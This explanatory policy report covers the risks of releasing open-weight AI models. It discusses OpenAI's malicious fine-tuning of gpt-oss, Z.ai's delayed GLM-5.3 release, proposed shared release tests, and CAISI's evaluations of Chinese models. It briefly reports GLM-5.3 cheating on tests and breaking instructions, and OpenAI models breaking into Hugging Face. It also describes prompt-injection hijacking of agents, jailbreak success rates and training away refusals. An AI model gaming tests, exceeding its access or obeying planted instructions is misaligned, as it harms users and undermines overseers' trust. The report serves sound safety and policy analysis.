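Hosted access still has some value when an equivalent open model appears, because running the free weights costs money. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. In a developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27 percent named high computing costs as a problem with open models, and 22 percent named a lack of specialised support. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. An American offer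 that included engineers and reliable service could keep some of its value after month G.

But for a country that has chips or can rent them, price may favour the open model even earlier. One run of UK AISI's simulated break-in cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got just as far. Many users would accept a model a few months older for little more than half the price, which makes b smaller from the start.

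The example also covers only one model. If the partner receives each new model on release, the value of its lead depends on how fast models improve. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, and that open models trail by about the same amount of time. If both figures hold, the partner always has a model that can complete tasks about twice as long as the best downloadable model.

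The same growth makes each open release more dangerous even if the gap stays constant. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total to reach this result, and similar spending failed against Google Chrome.

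Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview, a model with similar skills, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure doesn't show how many were fixed. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits, which may account for some of the gain. Epoch AI could not rule out that earlier models would have found the same flaws with the same spending.

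Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that withholding Mythos averted a disaster. He had argued that releasing its weights in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous about it.

If he is right, five months of withholding mostly gave companies more time to make repairs they would have needed anyway. That extra time is still useful in software, where a fix can reach users within weeks. It would help much less against an engineered virus if, as Amodei expects, the defence takes years to build. The gap would then have to last for years to protect people, and the United States cannot create one that long alone while other countries keep publishing weights.

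## What OpenAI tested before it released gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous malicious users could make the model. Its researchers altered gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that the altered model stayed below the company's own threshold for serious danger and added little to what other open models could already do. Outside reviewers helped improve the tests, but OpenAI did not tell them exactly what the threshold was.

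### The release and its timing

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released its first two open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has about 117 billion parameters and the smaller about 21 billion. The larger fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Both work only with text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the company trained them much as it had trained its closed model o4-mini, and the larger one came close to o4-mini on standard tests. OpenAI did not release the weights of its stronger model, o3.

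The models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell them with few conditions. OpenAI also added a usage policy.

Sam Altman said on release day that OpenAI wanted to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible" and hoped the models would lead to new research (Fortune, 2025). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had given more commercial reasons in April. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he said startups and developers wanted models they could fine-tune for special tasks and run on their own machines, with full control of their data. Competition from China was apparently another motive, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

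OpenAI decided to make an open model before the AI Action Plan encouraged open weights. Altman announced the project in March, and in July OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely over safety concerns. OpenAI released gpt-oss 13 days after the plan came out. The plan might have influenced that date, but the order of events doesn't show that it did.

### What the researchers asked

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that these refusal rates reveal little about what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker can train the refusals away. OpenAI had similarly argued to NTIA that developers should test for "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

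The researchers therefore trained gpt-oss-120b further to find the most harm a determined attacker could get from it, a form of adversarial fine-tuning they call malicious fine-tuning. They wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

In biology, a model counts as High if it gives a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. This threshold limits the model's absolute danger, regardless of what else is available. Comparing gpt-oss with other open models instead measures its marginal risk, or how much danger it adds to what those models already pose, so a model can pass either test and fail the other.

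OpenAI's rules for its own models track three kinds of dangerous ability: biology, hacking, and self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues tested the first two. They left out self-improvement because they judged that gpt-oss was far from OpenAI's High threshold for it and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this.

The researchers imagined a technically skilled attacker who had good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and who could gather specialist data. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but the budget is still generous. The original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The researchers also used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match.

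OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, and confirmed that this version had kept its general abilities. It also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI has not released any of these versions, and the paper describes the training only in outline.

For comparison, the researchers used o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it.

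### Biology

OpenAI's researchers ran four biology tests of their own. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. The long-form questions cover the stages of making a biological weapon. In ProtocolQA, the model must find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench sets the same task with 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and were not available online.

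These are the main scores, in percent, from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, with the expert scores OpenAI used as a yardstick:

| Test | gpt-oss before alteration | gpt-oss altered for biology | Best other open model | o3 without refusals | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 63 |
| Long-form questions | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | about 20 |
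| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

On every test except the long-form questions, the expert figure is a score that only about one expert in five would beat.

A high refusal rate can hide how much a model knows. On the long-form questions, gpt-oss scored zero before it was altered, because it refused to answer, and 71.5 afterwards, far above the experts. But the Chinese models did about as well once the testers got round their refusals, so anyone could already download a model with this knowledge.

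The altered model was much weaker at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment. It scored well below both o3 and the experts on the two troubleshooting tests, even though the researchers had added training data to address that weakness. It also can't process a photograph of a failed experiment, which limits its use in a laboratory.

The altered model scored close to o3 on the other two tests. Wallace and colleagues describe it as one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but it is about one point behind in the scores above, so the two models are best treated as level on that test.

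The altered gpt-oss outscored other open models on three of four tests. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss had a statistically significant lead even before it was altered. Wallace and colleagues accept that publishing gpt-oss may have added a small amount of new biological capability. Their comparison probably exaggerates that amount, because they did not fine-tune the Chinese models in the same way or let them search the web.

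SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, ran four more tests. The altered model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than a search product that appeared to be built on DeepSeek R1. But on virology, the DeepSeek product led 44.8 to 36.4.

SecureBio finished its work before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, and those two models strengthened the case for release. The altered gpt-oss led the other open models on tacit knowledge by only 1 point, but it would have led by 7 without Kimi K2. A model's marginal risk can therefore fall while its developer waits, because someone else has released an open model. Like NTIA's comparisons, this one can miss a series of small increases in risk, so Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk too.

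The study also offers some evidence about leaving dangerous material out of training data. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. It had not halved them for o4-mini, but the two models did about equally well on biology tests once neither refused to answer. Halving the data therefore seems to have made little difference, though this doesn't show that stricter filtering would fail.

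### Hacking

The malicious training did less to improve the model's hacking. The researchers used puzzles in which a model has to break into a system or program to find a hidden string of text. On professional-level puzzles, the training raised the model's score slightly, and the gain could have been chance. OpenAI reported that this score was 3 percentage points below o3's.

OpenAI also built five simulated networks, four of them easy, in which a model had to link several steps into a complete attack. No model, including o3, completed any of them unaided.

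Unlimited retries would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. A well-funded group could afford that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

The model had never refused these hacking tasks, so removing its refusals didn't improve its results. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. This suggests that a model could become much better at hacking by getting better at long tasks, without anybody training it to attack.

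The hacking tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they helped show whether gpt-oss reached High, but not whether it was better at hacking than the open models people could already download.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either domain. The original summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The summary in the version for the 2026 ICLR conference instead describes the "net new harm" from the release as limited.

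### What METR could check

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR published its account of the review in October 2025. Before making its recommendations, it saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an altered o4-mini. OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' comments into account, and METR read the results once they were published.

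METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA. This test was important because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests OpenAI was then using. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also gave the altered model more practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and reported more clearly whether a model had refused or lacked the ability to answer. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight.

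METR considered five of the six urgent recommendations fully adopted. The exception was a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that it rates models through a "holistic process" that weighs test results, likely threats and safeguards. When METR followed up, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

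Outsiders can therefore see that the altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't tell how far either model was from the High threshold. The distance may have been small. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, and OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, saying that drafts are confidential. The reference concerned the criteria for High, the point on which METR was least satisfied.

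OpenAI also kept the review narrow. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea, or what would happen if someone with more resources than the imagined attacker improved the model. In METR's example, a biology startup retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the result. An attacker could then start from work that would have been too expensive to do alone. This is a gap in the study, since people often adapt and republish open models.

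### How much the result covers

The study supports only the conclusion that, in August 2025, a skilled attacker with a few million dollars probably could not have made gpt-oss-120b much more useful for biological attacks than the open models already available, or better at hacking than o3. The evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests of a model it wanted to release, and it doesn't cover other kinds of danger.

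The scores also measure the model's potential for harm only indirectly. Most of the biology tests use harmless questions in place of difficult steps in making a weapon, and nobody measured whether the model helped a novice in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues add that their training data was fairly small and their software tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

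The models in the comparison are now far out of date. In 2025, OpenAI judged its most capable released models well below High in hacking. By September 2026, it had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", one level above High, according to its *Path to Astra*. Open models have advanced too. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on a set of long hacking scenarios from the security firm Irregular. Kimi K3 can now solve some of them, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

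Biology scores have also risen. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54 percent on the virology test, compared with 36.4 percent for the altered gpt-oss. The comparison is rough because the two models answered different sets of questions.

These advances make gpt-oss less of a concern, since an attacker can now download something better. But they also mean OpenAI's two questions might no longer have the same answer, because a new open model could add little to what Kimi K3 already offers and still reach High capability.

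In October 2025, OpenAI published another pair of open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard, which sort text according to a policy that the user writes. OpenAI had fine-tuned them from gpt-oss without adding any biology or hacking data, and decided that the earlier worst-case study still applied. That was reasonable, because an attacker could already start from gpt-oss.

OpenAI's list of releases from July 9 to November 4, 2026 includes GPT-6 Astra and several other closed models, but no open-weight ones. For both of the open releases described here, OpenAI relied on a study that gpt-oss had passed, so they don't show whether it would withhold a model that failed.

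## Adversarial fine-tuning as a shared test for release

Adversarial fine-tuning could give developers everywhere a common test of which weights are safe to publish. It measures what a model can do after someone trains it for misuse, so the result need not depend on which country the model comes from. If American and Chinese developers both withheld any model that failed, Washington could credibly deny that it judges models by nationality. Foreigners could still object to its power to cut them off from hosted models.

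Nobody has agreed on such a standard. Özcan and colleagues found that, in 2025, outsiders could not check whether companies followed even their own safety rules. Meta, for instance, published Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own framework. The nearest Chinese counterpart to OpenAI's work on gpt-oss came a year later and was a very different kind of test.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

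On August 14, 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. The company had trained the model to find flaws in software, and it wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning real flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2.

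Subscribers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own products immediately, but the company reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights. Concordia AI had written a risk framework with Z.ai that year, so Wagner is not fully independent.

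Z.ai published the weights on August 28 after what it called two extra weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026) reported at the launch that the aim was to limit the model's ability to attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence.

Little is known about how Z.ai checked this. The testing it described most fully was a search for flaws in other people's software. 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, reports that Z.ai and more than ten security teams, including groups from Tsinghua University and Tencent, found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. The search helps the software's owners and shows how capable the models are, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do by retraining them. The model card explains in detail how Z.ai ran its hacking benchmarks, but it gives no results from the two-week review,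 no pass mark, and no scores for a version Z.ai deliberately made dangerous.

Some of the protections could not work on downloaded copies. Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks, but only the training is in the weights that people download. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used and modified the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The licence requires a security review only for companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, so it does not cover most of the people who might be a concern.

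A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. CAISI had already published an assessment of the model's hacking ability.

Before it finished the review, Z.ai had announced roughly when it would publish the weights, so the review could improve the safeguards but probably could not have stopped the release. By contrast, OpenAI set no new date when it postponed gpt-oss in July 2025. Z.ai's delay also gave defenders very little time. At the rates Commey assumed for sophisticated attackers, and if defenders need six months on average, a two-week head start succeeds about 7 percent of the time.

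Still, a Chinese company accepted a delay to a flagship release and publicly gave safety as the reason. That makes a common test easier to imagine than it was in 2025.

### What a standard would have to fix

Two developers can both say that they tested a model before release even if their tests were barely comparable. A shared standard would have to specify the attacker's budget and skill, the data, the domains, the comparison models, the pass mark, who runs the test, and what they publish.

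The attacker's budget alone can decide whether a model passes. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that safeguards added after a model's main training have struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps of harmful retraining, where each step is one update to the weights. If each developer chose its own budget, one could stop after ten steps and pass a model that would have failed after a hundred.

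Skill matters as much as money in adversarial fine-tuning. Hacking practice barely improved gpt-oss, even with OpenAI's best training methods, but GLM-5.3 suggests that this result may not hold for other models. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and more than doubled the ExploitBench score through further training alone. According to 杨, Z.ai used dozens of times as many environments for long tasks as before. Few attackers could match that effort, but a government might. A low-budget test of GLM-5.2 would probably not have revealed how much it could improve.

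A tester with poor data may mount a weak attack and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Wallace and colleagues had plenty of cryptography puzzles for their hacking tests but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A standard should also specify whether testers may restore material that the developer filtered out of the training data. Wallace and colleagues think that doing so might have increased gpt-oss's capabilities more than the training they used.

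A developer that chooses which domains to test can leave out the one in which its model is most dangerous. OpenAI gave reasons for skipping self-improvement, and Z.ai's model card reports hacking scores but none for biological weapons. Developers also can't safely limit the test to abilities they meant to create. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai wanted a model that was good at finding flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them went beyond that goal.

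If the rule depends on marginal risk, a developer has an incentive to compare its model with strong ones, because this makes the added risk look small. It might even choose a closed model, although that comparison would be a poor reason to publish weights.

The date of the comparison also matters, because without a fixed date a developer could wait for someone else's release to make its own model acceptable. On ExploitBench, the best open model in June 2026 was GLM-5.2, at 24.4 percent. Kimi K3 reached 32.2 percent in July, and CAISI confirmed that it had overtaken GLM-5.2. A new open model scoring 35 percent would have added almost 11 points in June and about 3 after Kimi K3. It would have added nothing after the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

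The threshold for release has to be set before the test. Otherwise, a developer that wants to release a model can decide afterwards that the scores were low enough. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for gpt-oss, but METR never saw them. METR would ideally like developers to publish thresholds that stay the same from one model to the next. Because new tests keep appearing, it would accept regular updates, provided that the public or outside reviewers see the updated thresholds before any evaluation that uses them.

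The choice of who runs the test is mainly a question of trust. A developer that tests its own model has a reason to stop testing early, but if only an American agency ran the tests, Beijing would see the standard as another American restriction. UK AISI has already run the same hacking tests on Chinese open models and closed models from elsewhere, so such testing is technically feasible. China would probably not let Britain or the United States decide what Chinese companies may publish, and Washington would hardly accept a Chinese examiner. It would be more realistic for each government to test its own developers' models by an agreed method. Other governments could then repeat the test once the weights were public. That check would come too late to stop a bad release, but it would expose a lenient examiner. It would not help if an American model failed and Washington let the company publish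 it anyway, which would revive the complaint.

If testers publish only a verdict, Brazil and India have to take it on trust, but publishing everything would show attackers how to do the same fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline and judged that the benefits of openness then outweighed the danger. A standard could require roughly the same level of disclosure, with the budget, domains, comparison models, pass mark and scores made public and the training data shared only among accredited testers.

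### Absolute and marginal pass marks

The choice between an absolute pass mark and a marginal one has consequences that are easy to miss when looking at a single release. Suppose testers could measure danger on one scale, where a model above 50 is too dangerous to publish and the best open model scores 40. An absolute rule forbids any release above 50, while a marginal-risk rule allows any release that scores at most 5 points above the best open model available.

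| Release | Best open model beforehand | New model's score | Marginal rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 45 | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 45 | 50 | Pass | Pass |
| Third | 50 | 55 | Pass | Fail |

The third model is too dangerous by assumption, yet it passes the marginal rule without anyone cheating. The three models might come from three different companies, each of which can truthfully say that it added only a little. A smaller allowance would only delay the problem. At 1 point per release, the eleventh model crosses the line. The rule-makers could instead compare every new model to a fixed score of 40, but the marginal rule would then become an absolute one with a pass mark of 45.

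Noisy test results make small allowances more of a problem. Wallace and colleagues report that the uncertainty on some of their tests is several percentage points wide, about the size of the allowance in this example. A developer could therefore run the test repeatedly and submit the luckiest result.

The absolute rule has a different weakness. It ignores what companies outside the agreement do. If one of them publishes a model at 60, a model at 55 adds very little danger, but the rule still forbids it. The companies that obey the rule then lose users, and the public gains almost no safety. Lambert objects to American restrictions on the same grounds.

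A combination would handle both problems better. Developers could publish any model scoring up to 50, and above 50 they could match the most dangerous model already public but not exceed it. After the outsider's release at 60, members could publish at 55 or 60 but not at 61. The limit could then rise only if a member broke the rule or an outsider published a more dangerous model. Members would be somewhat tempted to welcome such a release, or even to help an outsider publish first, so the agreement would need a way to respond to the release itself.

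Real tests don't produce a single danger score, and a model could be far above the threshold in hacking but far below it in biology. The rule would have to apply to each domain separately. Otherwise, an open model that is dangerous in one domain could be used to justify releasing a model that is dangerous in another.

### Making models resist retraining

A shared test would be much less restrictive if developers could make models that stayed safe after retraining. Most safeguards don't survive retraining because developers add them after the model has learned the information it is supposed to withhold.

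O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford University, tried to keep models from learning about biological threats in the first place. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed documents related to those threats. They flagged suspect documents with a keyword list, and in one version they used a small classifier to recheck some of them. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used in training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

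The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. A second kind of safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences tested held against retraining combined with supplied information.

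In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models against unwanted knowledge as well as filtering it out, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They first removed the most medical fifth of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. Finally, they retrained each model on medical papers and measured how much text it needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

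In models with about a billion parameters, adversarial fine-tuning took 0.10 million tokens to overcome filtering alone and 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, to overcome filtering with the extra suppression. A common method of removing knowledge after training raised the figure only to 0.15 million. The advantage of the extra suppression grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 in the largest, although the largest used slightly different settings. The suppression did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject it was meant to preserve.

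Even 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the text the model originally trained on. If that proportion held for a model that cost $300 million to train, an attacker could undo the suppression for about $30,000. That might not recover everything, since the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions when the attack ended. The tested model is also tiny by current standards, with a billion parameters to GLM-5.3's 753 billion, so the result may not carry over to larger models at all.

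The two studies also show that claims of resistance are hard to compare. Filtering alone appears to withstand 300 million tokens of retraining in one and only 100,000 in the other. But one measured answers to questions about dangerous biology and the other how well a model predicted medical papers, and they used different models and filters. A standard that required only "resistance to retraining" would therefore mean very little. *TamperBench* (2026) partly addresses this with a benchmark that tests models against many kinds of tampering in a common format. It also warns that developers often test safety only on the original version of a model, which can make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

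A successful attack shows that somebody can make the model dangerous, while a failed attack, even a good one, shows only that these testers could not do so with this data and this budget. Defences against fine-tuning have a poor record, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds to it. A pass is therefore best read as information about the cost of an attack, since a skilled team spent a certain amount and did not succeed. The cost that matters is the one facing the best-funded attacker who is likely to try, because that attacker can publish the altered model for everyone else.

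### Objections to a shared test

One objection is that the test is dangerous. Testers need hazardous data and an excellent training system, and if they succeed, they produce a model that nobody should have. An international body that held the most dangerous version of every new model would be a very attractive target for thieves.

Harmless substitutes reduce the problem. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used them, and so did Glarou and Jaggi. The few government laboratories that already handle dangerous material would still have to check how well the substitutes predict performance on it. The testers could also work on the developer's own computers, so that the weights never leave the building, and delete the fine-tuned version afterwards. The training system is harder to replace, because a government tester with weaker methods than OpenAI's might pass a model that OpenAI would fail.

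Small developers would object to the cost. A full test using the attacker's budget that OpenAI assumed could add roughly a quarter or more to the cost of training a model like gpt-oss-120b, not including pay for the biologists.

Most small developers should never need the full test. Removing a model's refusals takes comparatively little work, and only models that then scored near the pass mark would go on to the expensive stage. The exemption should depend on those scores rather than on a model's size, because Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models may reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

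Adapted models raise the same worry on a larger scale. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 lists 3 fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Testing every one would be unreasonable, and unnecessary if the original had passed a proper test. A model that withstood a skilled attacker with $5 million has, in effect, already been tested against most changes that cost less. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it released gpt-oss-safeguard. A company that spent more, like the biology startup in METR's example, would need a new test. The $5 million limit would have to apply to total spending since the tested version, or a series of cheap changes could add up to an expensive one that nobody had checked.

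A more serious problem is that a model might pass a fair test in March and fail in September, after somebody finds a better way to fine-tune it. Retesting wouldn't undo the release, but it would warn defenders and show whether the threshold for the next model should be lower.

Engineers would usually add a safety margin. In the earlier example, the danger line is 50, so testers who expect later methods to add 10 points would set the pass mark at 40. The best open model already scores 40, so no developer could publish anything more capable. Even this restrictive margin may be too small, since further training raised the score of Z.ai's base model on ExploitBench by 30 points in two months. Most attackers could not repeat that, so a margin of 30 would be excessive for many models, but nobody yet has good evidence for the right figure.

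A closed model needs a smaller safety margin because its developer can still withdraw it. The maximum score allowed for publishing a model's weights would therefore have to be lower than the maximum for offering the same model as a hosted service. This would favour closed developers, but it would treat American and Chinese open models alike.

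## How the US government evaluates Chinese open models

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, already examines open models, though its published work has concentrated on Chinese ones. Between September 2025 and September 2026 it published at least five reports on Chinese models, one jointly with UK AISI. A shared test for releasing weights would probably start from these reports, and a foreign government would read them before deciding whether to trust American judgments about which models are dangerous.

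The reports deal with three dangers that officials often fail to distinguish. A model can harm the person or company using it, for example by following a hacker's hidden instructions. It can repeat a government's propaganda, or it can help someone who has downloaded the weights to harm other people. Only the third danger gives every country a reason to withhold weights, because choosing a different model protects a buyer from the first two but not from a criminal who uses a capable model.

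### The DeepSeek study

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software and hacking tasks solved | V3.1 | The best American model solved over 20 percent more |
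| Cost of similar performance | V3.1 | One American model cost 35 percent less on average |
| Agents following planted instructions | R1-0528 | 12 times likelier than American frontier models |
| Malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94 percent, against 8 percent for American models |
| Misleading Communist Party narratives repeated | DeepSeek models together | Four times as many as American models |

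An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a person's email, to carry out a task. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting an instruction in something it will read, so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details. The ratio of 12 doesn't measure how often this happened, because rates of 60 and 5 percent would give the same ratio as rates of 6 and 0.5 percent.

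Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers it when its training would normally make it refuse. The two results are easy to confuse because the ratio of 94 to 8 is also about 12. Both are for R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model.

The hijacking result matters to any company that lets a DeepSeek model handle its email. The jailbreak result matters to a company that offers a chatbot to the public and doesn't want customers misusing it. The jailbreak result is much less useful for judging the danger to other people, because users can train the refusals out of any downloaded model, American or Chinese.

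Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, drew a broader conclusion from CAISI's tests of one company's models. He said DeepSeek's weakness showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Taken at face value, that statement would also apply to Brazil's reliance on American AI.

### Danger to users, and political slant

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI planted 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. It then picked the strongest attack for each kind of scenario, and none of these worked on GLM-5.2. An automated system also searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than other open models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

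The GLM-5.2 result shows that Chinese models don't all share the weakness, though DeepSeek may not have fixed its problem, since GLM-5.2 comes from a different developer. A company choosing a model needs results for that specific model and can't reliably infer them from its country of origin.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a different fault in Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which broke its instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular. That is a good reason to be careful about giving it access to a company's systems. American models misbehave too, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

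The evidence on political slant is thinner. CAISI tested models for Chinese Communist Party talking points in its 2025 DeepSeek study, but not in its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The 2025 measure also counts only Chinese government narratives, so it can't show that the American models are neutral.

Slant is a serious fault in a model that helps pupils with history or summarises the news. Someone who downloads the weights can try to train it out, but has to notice it first. Slant makes no difference to a hacker who wants the model to write code for an attack.

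### Whether CAISI chooses tests that American models win

The secretary who oversees CAISI wants American AI to dominate, so the agency might be tempted to pick tests that favour American models. CAISI (2026) addressed this concern in its April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by committing to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which the model did well. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

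The result still depended heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's set included PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Keeping a test private stops developers from training for it, but also prevents experts in other countries from checking the result.

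CAISI combines the results into one score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On the scale CAISI reports, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

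V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

That is a large lead, but the score is an equally weighted average across five very different subjects. V4 Pro got 96 percent on one set of school mathematics problems and about 32 percent on a set of hacking puzzles. A government deciding whether a model's weights are too dangerous to publish learns little from the average. It needs the hacking score and a biology score.

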